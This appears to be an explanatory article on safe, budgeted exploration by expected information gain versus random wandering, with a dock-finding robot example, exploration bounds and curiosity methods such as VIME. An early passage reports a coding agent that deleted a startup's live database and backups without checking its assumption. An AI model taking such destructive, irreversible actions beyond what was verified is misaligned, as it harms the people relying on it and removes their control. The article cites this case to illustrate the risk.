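# Budgeted exploration by information gain over safe actions, compared with random wandering, in autonomous agents

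## Learning an unfamiliar environment with few and safe actions

Exploration, in robotics and machine learning, means acting in order to find out how an environment works. The agent may be a robot in a building it has no map of, or a program that runs commands on a company's servers. It takes an action, observes the result, and chooses again. In random wandering, the agent chooses actions at random, without using what it has learned about the gaps in its knowledge. In directed exploration, it uses a record or model of what is still unknown to decide what to do next. A cautious version of directed exploration considers only actions the agent has reason to think safe, picks those from which it expects to learn most, and ends when learning more is no longer worth the resources it takes.

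Exploration uses resources even when nothing goes wrong. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) describes a robot that has to map a quantity such as air pollution across a region. Each sensor reading takes energy and time, and so does each trip between measuring points. A software agent uses computing time, runs up fees for the services it calls, and keeps people waiting.

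Some actions also do damage that the agent cannot repair. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. The agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with one call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain and published its answer, which Jacobs quotes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. By that account, the agent guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy, without checking whether the live system shared the same storage volume or reading the provider's documentation. A language model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and Crane emphasized the surrounding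 systems more, since the provider's interface wiped a volume and its backups without any confirmation. Still, the agent could have first looked up where the volume was in use, which would have taken little effort and changed nothing.

### A robot looking for its dock

A much smaller case has the same elements. A robot with a limited battery is in the corridor of an unfamiliar building. Its charging dock is in one of eight rooms, numbered 1 to 8, and the robot has no information about which one.

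The robot can scan from the corridor. A scan uses 1 unit of battery, changes nothing in the building, and indicates whether the dock is in rooms 1 to 4 or rooms 5 to 8. The indication is correct 90% of the time, and errors in different scans are independent. The robot can also probe a room by opening its door and looking in. A probe uses 2 units of battery and shows for certain whether the dock is in that room, and the robot can close the door afterwards.

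One more door, at the end of the corridor, leads to a full floor plan that would resolve all the robot's uncertainty about the layout at once. Going through it also carries a 5% chance of a fall from which the robot cannot recover. Researchers use the term "trap" for a state that no later action can get the agent out of.

### What the agent does not know

The usual mathematical description of an environment in which an agent acts step by step is the Markov decision process. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

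M = ⟨S, A, P, r⟩

where S is the set of states the system can be in and A the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and r(s, a) is the reward the agent can expect for it. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent came to be there.

An agent in an unfamiliar environment typically knows what it can do and can tell where it is, but does not know P. Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, simulate this situation without rewards, so learning P is the only goal. One of their test environments is a maze of 36 rooms with four actions, each of which usually moves the agent in one compass direction but sometimes has a different result. Portals in some of the walls send it back to a base room. The agent must estimate 144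 probability distributions, one for each action in each room, and can gather data on each only while it is in that room. The dock robot has an easier task because its environment is one of eight candidates that differ only in the room where docking succeeds.

Let θ stand for whatever is unknown about the environment. The agent's belief is its probability distribution over what θ might be, given everything it has done and observed so far:

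b(θ) = P(θ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ)

with a for actions and o for observations. Popović, Ott and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Methods for Adaptive Informative Path Planning*, a survey of robots that plan their routes in order to gather data, define a robot's belief about its surroundings in this way. Bayesian updating revises the belief after each new observation. The agent multiplies the old probability of each θ by the probability that this θ gave to what it has just seen, then rescales the results so that they add up to one: b′(θ) ∝ P(o | θ, a) · b(θ).

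In the simplest of Little and Sommer's environments, which has ten states, the agent updates its estimates by counting. It starts by crediting every possible next state with one imaginary visit, so an untried action has an estimated probability of 1/10 of leading to any given state. If the agent tries the action once and lands in state 3, the estimate for state 3 rises to 2/11 and the estimate for each of the others falls to 1/11. If ten tries in a row all end in state 3, its estimate is 11/20. The starting belief, called the prior, strongly affects these estimates, and Little and Sommer gave their agents the same distribution they had used to generate the environments. Few agents outside a simulation start with such accurate information. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, though, because in the ten-state worlds and the mazes, agents that estimated one parameter of the prior as they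 went along soon performed as well.

Entropy puts the uncertainty of a belief into a single number, measured in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Eight equally likely rooms have log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the dock if each question halves the remaining rooms. If the robot came to put 90% on one room and spread the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven, the entropy would fall to 0.75 bits. At zero bits the robot would be certain but could still be wrong, because entropy measures only how spread out a belief is.

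### Uncertainty that data can remove, and noise

More data will show the robot where the dock is. No amount of data will stop a scan from coming out wrong one time in ten. The technical literature calls uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty that comes from randomness in the process itself *aleatoric*. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, a method for safe exploration, write both into one equation:

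sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ

The function f is unknown but fixed, so the agent can learn it from observations. The disturbance wₜ is drawn anew at every step, like a coin toss, so it stays unpredictable however well the agent knows f. An agent that mistakes this noise for something learnable can waste its whole budget on it.

The boundary between noise and ignorance is less firm than these definitions suggest. If a robot's wheels seem to slip at random, a moisture sensor might reveal that they slip on wet floors, which would mean that part of the apparent noise was ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) adds that a model that tracks more hidden variables can do the same. Researchers also disagree about what counts as noise.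 According to *Position* (2025), which discusses uncertainty in language-model agents, one school includes everything that the best model of a chosen type leaves unexplained, while another includes only what no model could explain from the available data.

A more important complication for an agent under safety rules is that its permitted actions may reveal nothing about what it needs to learn. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, starts with a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two places to observe. In one place, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In the other, every observation is the bit itself. An agent that observes only the coin flips still has its full bit of uncertainty after a million observations, while a single observation in the informative place would remove all of it. Even if observations there were wrong one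 time in ten, Young's bound implies that five of them would leave at most about 0.11 bits of uncertainty on average.

Young concludes that whether uncertainty is "removable" depends on both the uncertainty and the observations the agent can make. Safety rules limit those observations. If the only informative place is behind a door the agent may not open, its uncertainty is as permanent as if it came from noise, even though nothing random is involved. In some environments, therefore, an agent that explores safely will miss things that a more reckless one could have found out.

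### The whole problem in one line

With these pieces the task of a cautious explorer fits on one line:

maximise over π: E[H(b₀) − H(bₙ)], subject to aₜ ∈ Safeₜ at every step t, and c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ B

Here π is the agent's plan for choosing a sequence of n actions, in which later actions may depend on what earlier ones reveal. The agent's belief is b₀ before exploration and bₙ after it. The agent maximises the expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits, that it predicts from its actions. The safe set Safeₜ contains the actions that the agent can classify at step t as meeting the safety constraint with high probability. The cost of action a is c(a), and B is the exploration budget.

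Popović and colleagues state the objective and the budget in almost this form, but without the safety condition. So does *IA-TIGRIS* (2025), which presents a route planner for data-gathering robots and lists path length, energy and flight time as quantities the budget might limit. A separate literature covers the safety condition. The method of As and colleagues considers only policies (rules for acting) that it can certify as safe, and chooses those that lead through the parts of the environment where its model is most uncertain. It runs for a fixed number of episodes, which serves as a budget.

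The line refers to *expected* gain because, as Popović and colleagues explain, calculating a route's true value would require knowledge of the environment the robot is trying to learn. The robot has to use its belief about the environment instead. If that belief is poor, the robot will be wrong about both the environment and which parts of it are worth visiting.

Safety is a constraint on which actions the agent may take, so it rules out an unsafe action no matter how much information that action would provide. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) illustrates this in a small grid world. The explorer expects to gain far more by moving east than by its other moves, but it hasn't seen the ground on the way back, and one of the five possible heights of that ground would block its return. If the explorer must be certain that it can get back, it won't move east, but it will if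 the required probability is lowered enough. The dock robot faces the same kind of choice at the end of its corridor, and somebody has to decide whether a 95% chance of survival counts as "high probability".

The safe set carries a step number because it can grow. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated rover explores a map without knowing beforehand which moves are safe, and it has to establish that a move is safe before making it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every excursion to begin and end in the safe set, a property known as returnability. The set needs a starting point to grow from, so As and colleagues assume a seed set, which is some behaviour known to be safe before exploration begins, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. They call the theoretical study of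 safe exploration without any assumptions "an ill-posed problem".

Lopes and Montesano call the general problem of optimal exploration intractable, and the dock robot example suggests why. The robot's ten actions (one scan, eight room doors and the end door) give 100,000 possible sequences of five actions, and most of those sequences can turn out in several ways. Practical methods therefore approximate the optimal solution.

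Random wandering drops the information-gain objective. The agent chooses actions without using its beliefs, so it is no more likely to take an action that would teach it a great deal than one whose result it already knows. It usually ignores the safety condition too, because it draws from all available actions, including dangerous ones. Amin and colleagues warn that a randomly exploring agent may select unsafe actions repeatedly, which is a serious problem for physical robots. If the dock robot chose uniformly among its ten actions, it would take the end door one time in ten, giving each draw a 1-in-200 chance of destroying it. A designer can fix this by restricting the random draw to safe actions. The agent then wanders until it has used up its battery budget, regardless of how much it has learned.

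## When random wandering is enough and when it fails

Random wandering takes a few lines of code and no knowledge of the environment, so a designer needs a reason to build anything more elaborate. In the simplest version, the agent gives every available action the same probability at every step. When the actions are movements, mathematicians call the resulting path a random walk.

Many learning agents act randomly only some of the time, using a method called epsilon-greedy. The agent estimates how good each action is. With probability ε (epsilon) it chooses an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it chooses the action with the highest estimate. With four actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action with the highest estimate 92.5% of the time and each of the other three 2.5% of the time. Designers typically lower ε as the agent learns. A variant, Boltzmann exploration, always chooses at random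 but gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability.

Thrun (1992), in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, divided exploration methods into undirected and directed ones. Amin and colleagues start from this distinction and count all the methods above as undirected. Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration use what the agent has learned about rewards, but they can give an action it has tried a thousand times the same chance as one it has never tried. Lecture notes on exploration from the Technion give simple examples of directed methods, such as heading for the state the agent has visited least often, or for one it has not visited recently.

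### A corridor and a combination lock

Suppose an agent stands at the closed end of a corridor and the exit is 20 cells away. At each step it moves one cell forward or back with equal probability, except at the closed end, where it can only go forward. Let Tₖ be the average number of steps it needs to get from cell k to cell k + 1 for the first time. T₀ is 1. From any later cell the agent advances at once half the time. The other half it drops back a cell and has to make up both moves:

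Tₖ = 1 + ½(Tₖ₋₁ + Tₖ), so Tₖ = Tₖ₋₁ + 2

The successive cells therefore take 1, 3, 5, up to 39 steps, for a total of 400. An agent that remembers where it has been and always walks to the nearest new cell needs 20 steps. Whether that difference matters depends on how long a step takes. In a simulator, nobody would notice it. A robot that takes ten seconds per step would need over an hour instead of three minutes and twenty seconds.

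Now suppose the agent must get ten choices right in a row, with two actions to choose from each time, and any mistake sends it back to the start. A combination lock works like this, and so does an installation program that starts over after a wrong entry. Let Eₖ be the average number of steps a random agent needs to make k right choices in a row. To get one further, it has to reach that point and then guess right, which on average takes two attempts:

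Eₖ₊₁ = 2(Eₖ + 1)

Starting from E₁ = 2, this gives 6, 14, 30 and so on, up to 2,046 steps for the whole sequence. An agent that remembers its mistakes needs at most 65 steps. In the worst case, it guesses wrong once at each of the ten positions. A mistake at position i takes i steps, including the right choices repeated to get there, so the ten mistakes take 55 steps and the final run without mistakes takes 10.

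On the lock with 20 positions, the random agent needs about 2.1 million steps, and the agent with a memory needs at most 230. A random walk gets through the corridor, which is also 20 steps long, in 400 steps because a wrong step there loses only one cell of progress, not all of it as on the lock.

Epsilon-greedy does not help on the lock. Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, point out that the greedy choices can undo the agent's progress for a very long time, which may make epsilon-greedy slower than choosing every action at random. If the agent has found some small reward at the start and come to prefer the wrong action everywhere, then with ε = 0.1 it makes the right choice one time in twenty, and ten right choices in a row about once in ten trillion attempts.

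### Whitehead's result and the reply to it

Some agents wander at random even though their designers didn't intend it. Whitehead (1991), in *A Complexity Analysis of Cooperative Mechanisms in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward it can expect from each action in each state. In his tasks, the agent got a reward of 1 for entering the goal and nothing for anything else, and all its estimates started at zero. The estimates stayed at zero until the agent first reached the goal, so until then it had no basis for preferring one action to another and chose at random.

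The time to first success depends mostly on P₊, the fraction of actions that move the agent away from the goal, counting only actions that change its distance from the goal. P₋ is the fraction that move it closer. The depth of the environment is the greatest distance from the goal that the agent can reach. If P₊ is above one half, the expected search time grows exponentially with depth, with base P₊/P₋. If P₊ is exactly one half, the time grows only in proportion to depth.

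A small bias away from the goal is enough to make random search impractical. For a goal ten steps away in an environment 50 steps deep, where every action changes the distance, Whitehead's model gives about 100 steps if P₊, the probability that a random action moves the agent away from the goal, is 0.45. It gives 910 steps if P₊ is 0.5 and roughly 1.08 million if it is 0.55. Whitehead thought that values above one half were likely in many interesting problems, such as a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most of the available actions are useless or take it further from a working engine. His proof covers only idealised environments, in which nearly every state has the same mix of good and bad actions, though he expected similar results elsewhere.

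Whitehead's remedy was to add a critic who comments on the learner's actions or a skilled agent it can watch. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replied that a much smaller change would do. The designer can penalize every action by 1. Once the agent has tried an action without reaching the goal, its estimate for that action drops below zero, so it next tries actions whose estimates are still zero. Setting the initial estimates high has a similar effect, because each failed attempt lowers one of them. In a longer paper, *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons proved tight limits on the search time for both changes.

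Koenig and Simmons report in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993) that, with a penalty for each action, the worst case for n states is on the order of n³ steps. No agent that starts without knowing what its actions do can guarantee a better order across all environments. In some environments, however, an agent can do much better by also keeping a map and taking the shortest known route to the next untried action. In one of the paper's examples, which has 101 states, the formulas give a worst case of at least 62,475 steps without a map and at most 3,974 with one.

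The reply does not refute Whitehead's result about random search. After the change, the agent's estimates also record what it has already tried, so it explores in a directed way instead of wandering. Koenig and Simmons showed that this requires only one stored number per action, which the agent was already storing.

The agent's record has to include where actions lead, not just how often it has tried them. In *Easy and Hard Testbeds for Real-Time Search Algorithms* (1996), Koenig and Simmons studied edge counting, a rule that always picks the action the agent has taken least often in its current state. Claude Shannon used the same rule in the late 1940s for an electronic mouse that searched a maze. Edge counting involves no chance, but it tries every action in a state equally often, as a random walk does in the long run. On a ten-step lock whose first step cannot go wrong, Koenig and Simmons's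 formula gives a worst case of 1,534 steps for edge counting, the same number a random walk needs on average. The agent counts how often it has tried each action but doesn't use the fact that half of them sent it back to the start.

Edge counting does well in environments where as many actions lead into each state as out of it, with a worst case again of order n³. Grid worlds and sliding-tile puzzles usually have this property, and researchers have long used both to test search methods. Koenig and Simmons concluded that such tests cannot separate efficient methods from inefficient ones. Success in a grid world is therefore very weak evidence of how random wandering would do on an engine or a lock.

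### What chance has in its favour

A random agent needs no model, no memory and almost no computation. Counting how often an agent has tried each action in each state is easy in a maze of 36 rooms, but impossible for a robot arm whose joints can take any angle, so the designer has to train an approximation instead.

Random wandering also works when the agent's model would be wrong, because it doesn't use one. Suppose the dock robot's starting belief gives room 7 a probability of zero, perhaps because someone entered the wrong building plan. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero, so the expected information gain from opening door 7 is always zero. If the dock is there, a robot that relies on its belief may never find it. A robot that opens room doors at random will find it after eight probes on average, using 16 units of battery. A robot with no false belief that remembers which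 doors it has opened needs an average of 4.5 probes and 9 units. Wandering therefore uses less than twice as much battery here, which may be acceptable in return for protection against a bad plan.

Random walks can sometimes get a planning program out of a region where it has no guidance faster than a systematic search can. One systematic method, breadth-first search, examines every state one step away, then every state two steps away, and so on. The program can instead take random walks of fixed length, starting over after each failure. According to *Breadth-First Search vs. Restarting Random Walks for Escaping Uninformed Heuristic Regions* (2025), the random walks are faster on average if a single walk has a high enough chance of getting out. Suppose each state leads to three new ones, and one in a hundred of the states ten steps away is an exit. The random walks need about 1,000 steps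 on average, while breadth-first search has to examine 29,524 shallower states before it reaches the first exit. If there is only one exit, the random walks need 590,490 steps on average, and breadth-first search examines at most 88,573 states. However, the program searches in its own memory, where it can start over without retracing its steps and nothing can break, while a robot would have to drive back after each failed walk.

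Liu and Brunskill asked which properties of an environment make random exploration provably sufficient. Their agent acts uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps, then always takes the action with the highest estimated value. This amounts to epsilon-greedy with ε dropping from 1 to 0 when the exploration budget runs out. They call random exploration sufficient if, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts clearly worse than the best policy grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A polynomial such as n³ can be large, but this limit rules out the doubling seen on the lock.

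The proof rests on the covering length L, the number of steps within which the agent has at least an even chance of having tried every action in every state. For a random walk over S states with A actions each, Liu and Brunskill show that

L ≤ 8A ln(4SA) · [2 ln(2/φₘᵢₙ) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1] · Σ 1/φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the share of its time that an endlessly wandering agent spends in state s, and φₘᵢₙ is the smallest of these shares. The number λ, which comes from the matrix of the walk's transition probabilities, is small when the environment has a bottleneck that a wanderer seldom gets through. From this bound and two others, they obtain three conditions. Any one of them is sufficient, provided the agent can get from every state to every other:

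- Neither 1/φₘᵢₙ nor 1/λ grows faster than a polynomial in the size of the environment. The part about φₘᵢₙ holds automatically if actions are "locally symmetric", which means that for any two states, each action leading from one to the other has a counterpart leading back with the same probability.
- All the actions in a state have nearly the same effect. The agent's choices then hardly matter, and a random walk does about as well as the best plan. The difference between any single action and the average one must be at most 2/(5D), where D is the longest expected travel time between two states under the best policy for the trip.
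- A single random step can lead from any state to any other, with a probability that isn't too small.

The corridor passes the first test, but the lock does not. An agent that wandered the corridor forever would spend 1/40 of its time in the exit cell, and that share would shrink only in inverse proportion to the corridor's length. In Liu and Brunskill's version of the ten-step lock, the agent would spend 1/1,024 of its time in the final state, and each additional step would halve that share.

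Their formula is much too loose for setting a budget, allowing about 54 million steps for the corridor. It is useful for distinguishing environments where wandering scales tolerably from those where it may not, and its results match experience. Most grid worlds meet the first condition, as does a standard test in which a taxi picks up passengers on a five-by-five grid. Liu and Brunskill argue that the video game Pong roughly meets it too, which may be why epsilon-greedy agents learn it easily, but they ignore the ball's speed and assume a predictable opponent. Epsilon-greedy agents notoriously fail at Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player has to cross several rooms full of hazards and each death sends the player back to the start, much as a wrong choice does on the lock.

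### When a wrong action is final

Every guarantee above, including those of Liu and Brunskill and of Koenig and Simmons, assumes that the agent can always return to where it was. If there is even one action the agent cannot recover from, the proofs no longer hold.

If each step carries a probability p of a fatal action, the agent survives n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a risk of 1% per step, a randomly wandering agent's chance of surviving 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. Raising that chance to 95% requires a risk of at most about 1 in 3,900 per step. Epsilon-greedy exploration only delays the loss. If one of a hundred actions is fatal and never looks best, an agent with ε = 0.1 has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it at each step, and its chance of survival falls to 0.13 after about 2,000 steps.

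Slow exploration also exposes the agent to danger for longer. Suppose every step carries the 1% risk, no matter how the agent chooses it. A random walker has about a 12% chance of reaching the corridor's exit alive, compared with 82% for an agent that walks straight there. On the lock, the random agent has about a 4% chance of finishing alive, compared with at least 52% for the agent that remembers its mistakes.

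In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments* (1991), Thrun and Moller simulated a robot that had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle and started over whenever it hit the obstacle or a wall. When it explored at random, it crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs, and the controller it learned from those runs found no path to the goal. A second robot kept a running estimate of where its model of the room was inaccurate and steered towards those places unless it predicted a collision. It crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both good paths.

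The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of directed exploration, because the second robot also spent part of its time heading for the goal. A third robot that spent almost all its time heading for the goal crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs, so avoiding known trouble explains only part of the improvement. 4,000 crashes are acceptable only in a simulator. Steering towards the unknown makes an agent learn faster, but it doesn't help the agent predict which unknown places will wreck it.

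### A checklist for choosing

1. List the actions the agent might draw and look for any it could not undo. If there are some, take them out of the draw. If nobody can tell which they are, work out (1 − p)ⁿ for a pessimistic p before letting the agent wander.
2. Ask how much progress a typical mistake destroys. If the agent can step back as easily as it stepped forward, as in a corridor or a grid, wandering will get there, in roughly the square of the distance for a corridor.
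3. If mistakes send the agent back to the start, count the right choices it has to make in a row. Three choices between two actions take a random agent 14 steps on average, which is no obstacle. Twenty take 2.1 million.
4. Put a price on a step. Wasting 95% of them is fine in a simulator that runs overnight, and usually not on a battery or a paid service.
5. If the agent can recognise a state it has been in before, have it record what it tried there and where that led. This costs very little and removes the worst failures of wandering.
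6. If the agent's model of the environment may be badly wrong, keep a small share of random draws among the safe actions, so that it sometimes looks where the model gives it no reason to.

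## Calculating how much an action is expected to teach

An agent that wanders at random never needs to know what an action would teach it. An agent that explores in a directed way has to estimate this before it acts, when it cannot yet know what it will observe. It can go through the possible observations one at a time, work out what it would believe after each, and average the reductions in uncertainty, giving more weight to the likelier observations:

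EIG(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · [H(b) − H(bₒ)]

EIG stands for expected information gain. The agent's current belief is b, and bₒ is the belief it would hold after observing o. P(o | a) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe if it takes action a, which it gets by averaging P(o | θ, a) over its belief about θ. All of these come from the agent's model, so it can calculate EIG without acting.

### Three forms of the same number

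The literature on exploration writes this quantity in three ways, and Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, give all of them. The first is the expected fall in entropy above. The second is the mutual information between the observation O and the unknown θ:

EIG(a) = H(O) − H(O | θ)

H(O) measures how unpredictable the observation is to the agent now. H(O | θ) measures how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew θ, which is the unpredictability due to noise. The difference is the unpredictability due to the agent not knowing θ.

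The third form uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

EIG(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · D(bₒ ‖ b), where D(bₒ ‖ b) = Σ_θ bₒ(θ) · log₂[bₒ(θ) / b(θ)]

The third form equals the first because the logarithm of the ratio splits into log₂ bₒ(θ) − log₂ b(θ). Averaged over observations, the first term gives minus the expected entropy after the action. The second term gives H(b), because the average of the beliefs the agent might hold afterwards, weighted by their probabilities, is its current belief. If the agent expected to change its mind in a particular direction, it should have done so already. The sum of the two terms is therefore the expected fall in entropy.

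The second form follows because P(o | a) · bₒ(θ) is the joint probability of o and θ given a. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore P(o, θ | a) / [P(o | a) · b(θ)], which is symmetric in o and θ. So, on average, observing o reduces uncertainty about θ by as much as knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about o.

Entropy reduction and KL divergence agree only on average. Suppose the dock robot gives room 7 a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among the other rooms, then opens door 7 and finds no dock. Its entropy rises from 0.75 to 2.81 bits, so it has lost about 2 bits of information as measured by entropy reduction. As measured by KL divergence, it has gained 3.32 bits, because its beliefs changed a lot. Both measures average 0.469 bits over the two possible results. A method that rewards an agent after it sees the result therefore has to specify which measure it uses, and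 most use KL divergence, which is never negative.

### The dock robot's first step

With eight equally likely rooms, the robot starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A scan is equally likely to point to either half of the building, so H(O) is 1 bit. Even if the robot knew where the dock was, the scan would be wrong one time in ten, which leaves 0.469 bits of noise. The expected gain is the difference, 0.531 bits.

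The other two forms give the same result. After a scan that points to rooms 1 to 4, each of those rooms has a probability of 22.5% and each of the others has 2.5%, so the entropy is 2.469 bits. The KL divergence is 0.9 · log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.2, which is also 0.531 bits.

A probe has a one-in-eight chance of finding the dock, which would remove all 3 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise seven rooms remain and the gain is only 0.193 bits. The average gain is 0.544 bits, slightly more than for a scan, but a probe uses 2 units of battery. Per unit, the scan yields 0.531 bits and the probe 0.272, so the robot should start with a scan.

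Going through the end door is expected to teach far more. It has a 95% chance of removing all 3 bits of uncertainty about the dock, and a fall reveals nothing about the dock, so the expected gain is 2.85 bits. It would score better than a scan if it used anything up to 5.3 units of battery. The 5% chance of destroying the robot lowers the score by just 0.15 bits, because a fall counts in the formula only as a failure to learn. An agent can include the safety of its actions among the things it tries to learn about, but a separate constraint has to protect it from the end door.

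### From experimental design to knowledge-seeking agents

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed rating a scientific experiment by how much it is expected to reduce entropy. David MacKay, in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection* (1992), applied the idea to learning programs that choose their own next data point. Little and Sommer (2013) note in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, the published version of their study of mazes, that psychologists have used a closely related formula to describe how people test hypotheses.

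In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) described an agent whose only goal is to gain information. Its belief can cover every environment a computer program could generate, and it chooses actions to maximise the total information it expects to gain over its future. They proved that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take, doesn't mistake noise for information, and avoids traps. No computer can exactly evaluate a belief that broad, so the agent serves as a theoretical standard.

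A far-sighted knowledge seeker avoids traps because an agent in a trap has nothing more to learn. If the dock robot were such an agent and had 14 units of battery, it would avoid the end door, because it could open seven doors and be sure of gaining all 3 bits. With only 4 units, no combination of safe actions yields 2.85 bits, so it would risk the fall. It would also enter any trap it had no reason to suspect.

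### When the belief is too large to calculate with

The robot can update a list of eight probabilities for every possible observation, but this is not feasible for larger problems. Houthooft and colleagues mention Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot whose state and action together take 26 numbers. Dividing each number into just ten ranges would give 10²⁶ combinations to keep track of.

Their own method, VIME, represents the belief with a neural network that predicts the next state. Each connection weight in the network has a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. This simple distribution, q, stands in for the exact belief, and the program adjusts it to lie as close to the exact belief as possible, a technique called variational inference. After each step, the program works out how far the new observation would shift q and adds the shift to the agent's reward:

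r′ = r + η · D(q after ‖ q before)

The number η sets how much information counts relative to the task's own reward. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent to maximise r′. Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated tasks that gave no reward until the agent achieved a goal, such as getting a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal, and VIME did significantly better.

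VIME measures information gain after the action, so it omits the forecast that the definition includes. The agent learns to seek out the kinds of situation it has learned from before, which works only while it can still learn from them.

Another approximation trains several networks on the same data and rewards the agent for going where their predictions disagree. Their predictions differ in places the agent has seldom visited because the networks have had little data to learn from there. With enough data, the predictions converge on the same average, even if individual results remain noisy. The drawback is having to train several models.

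*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2021) avoids both the repeated weight updates and the extra models. Its network summarises each transition in a hidden variable z. One part of the network predicts the distribution of z from the current state and action, and another infers it from these and the next state. The agent's reward is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which the program can calculate directly. This measures information about z, which describes a single transition, rather than about the fixed properties of the environment, so the formula alone does not guarantee that the agent gets no reward for pure noise.

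In tests without any task reward, Mazzaglia and colleagues divided the possible states of the car in the valley into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. The agent taking random actions visited about 15, and the agents using each of the three approximations visited about 90. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with more complicated dynamics, the hidden-variable method covered about 73% of the cells, the ensemble 60%, VIME 49% and random actions 17%.

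### Attraction to noise

Rewarding the agent whenever its prediction is wrong takes even less computation, but it also rewards the agent for observing noise. In the second form of the definition, the average surprise an agent can expect is H(O), which is the information gain plus the noise. A fair coin produces one bit of surprise on every toss but no information about anything, so an agent that seeks surprise can go on tossing it forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that finds a screen full of static and never leaves.

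Mazzaglia and colleagues added a noisy TV to the car task by giving the agent an extra action, like a remote control, that set an additional sensor reading to a random value. In one version the car stood still while the agent used the remote, and in the other it coasted. The table gives the percentage of cells visited, averaged over eight runs.

| Reward for exploring | No noise | Noise, car stands still | Noise, car rolls on |
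|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-variable gain | 91.8 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| Prediction error | 91.8 | 28.8 | 17.3 |
| None (random actions) | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.6 |

Prediction error guided exploration as well as any of the approximations to information gain when there was no noise, but it lost most of its advantage over random actions when noise was added. The approximations all lost some coverage too, though much less. Exact information gain, by contrast, would have given the remote no value once the agent understood it.

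The losses may arise partly because an agent needs time to recognize noise. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (Schwartenbeck et al., 2019) describes a simulated agent that could choose between a small certain reward and a gamble with unknown odds. The gamble paid out half the time. The agent chose it for about ten trials, until it was confident of the odds, and then switched to the certain reward. The gamble's results were still unpredictable, but the agent had little left to learn from them. A neural network processing camera images may need far more than ten trials.

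Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, propose rewarding the agent for improvements in its predictions. One network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the second network's estimate minus the first's current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Static is as unpredictable after the update as before it, so it earns almost no reward once both networks have settled. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the reward for random transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for a method that estimates the noise and subtracts it.

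Hou and colleagues also tested their learning-progress method on a noisy version of the car task. The noise reduced its coverage by 12%, from 76.5% to 67.0% of the cells, and reduced the coverage of six other methods by between 33% and 86%. Ensemble disagreement covered 91% of the cells without noise and 61% with it. The learning-progress method's lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of almost 15 points. Without noise, it was clearly worse than ensemble disagreement, possibly in part because a reward for progress is low where the model has not yet begun to improve.

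Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero and is never less than a fixed multiple of the gain. This rules out the agent being permanently attracted to static. But the reward can exceed that multiple by any amount, so the agent may still rank two informative places incorrectly.

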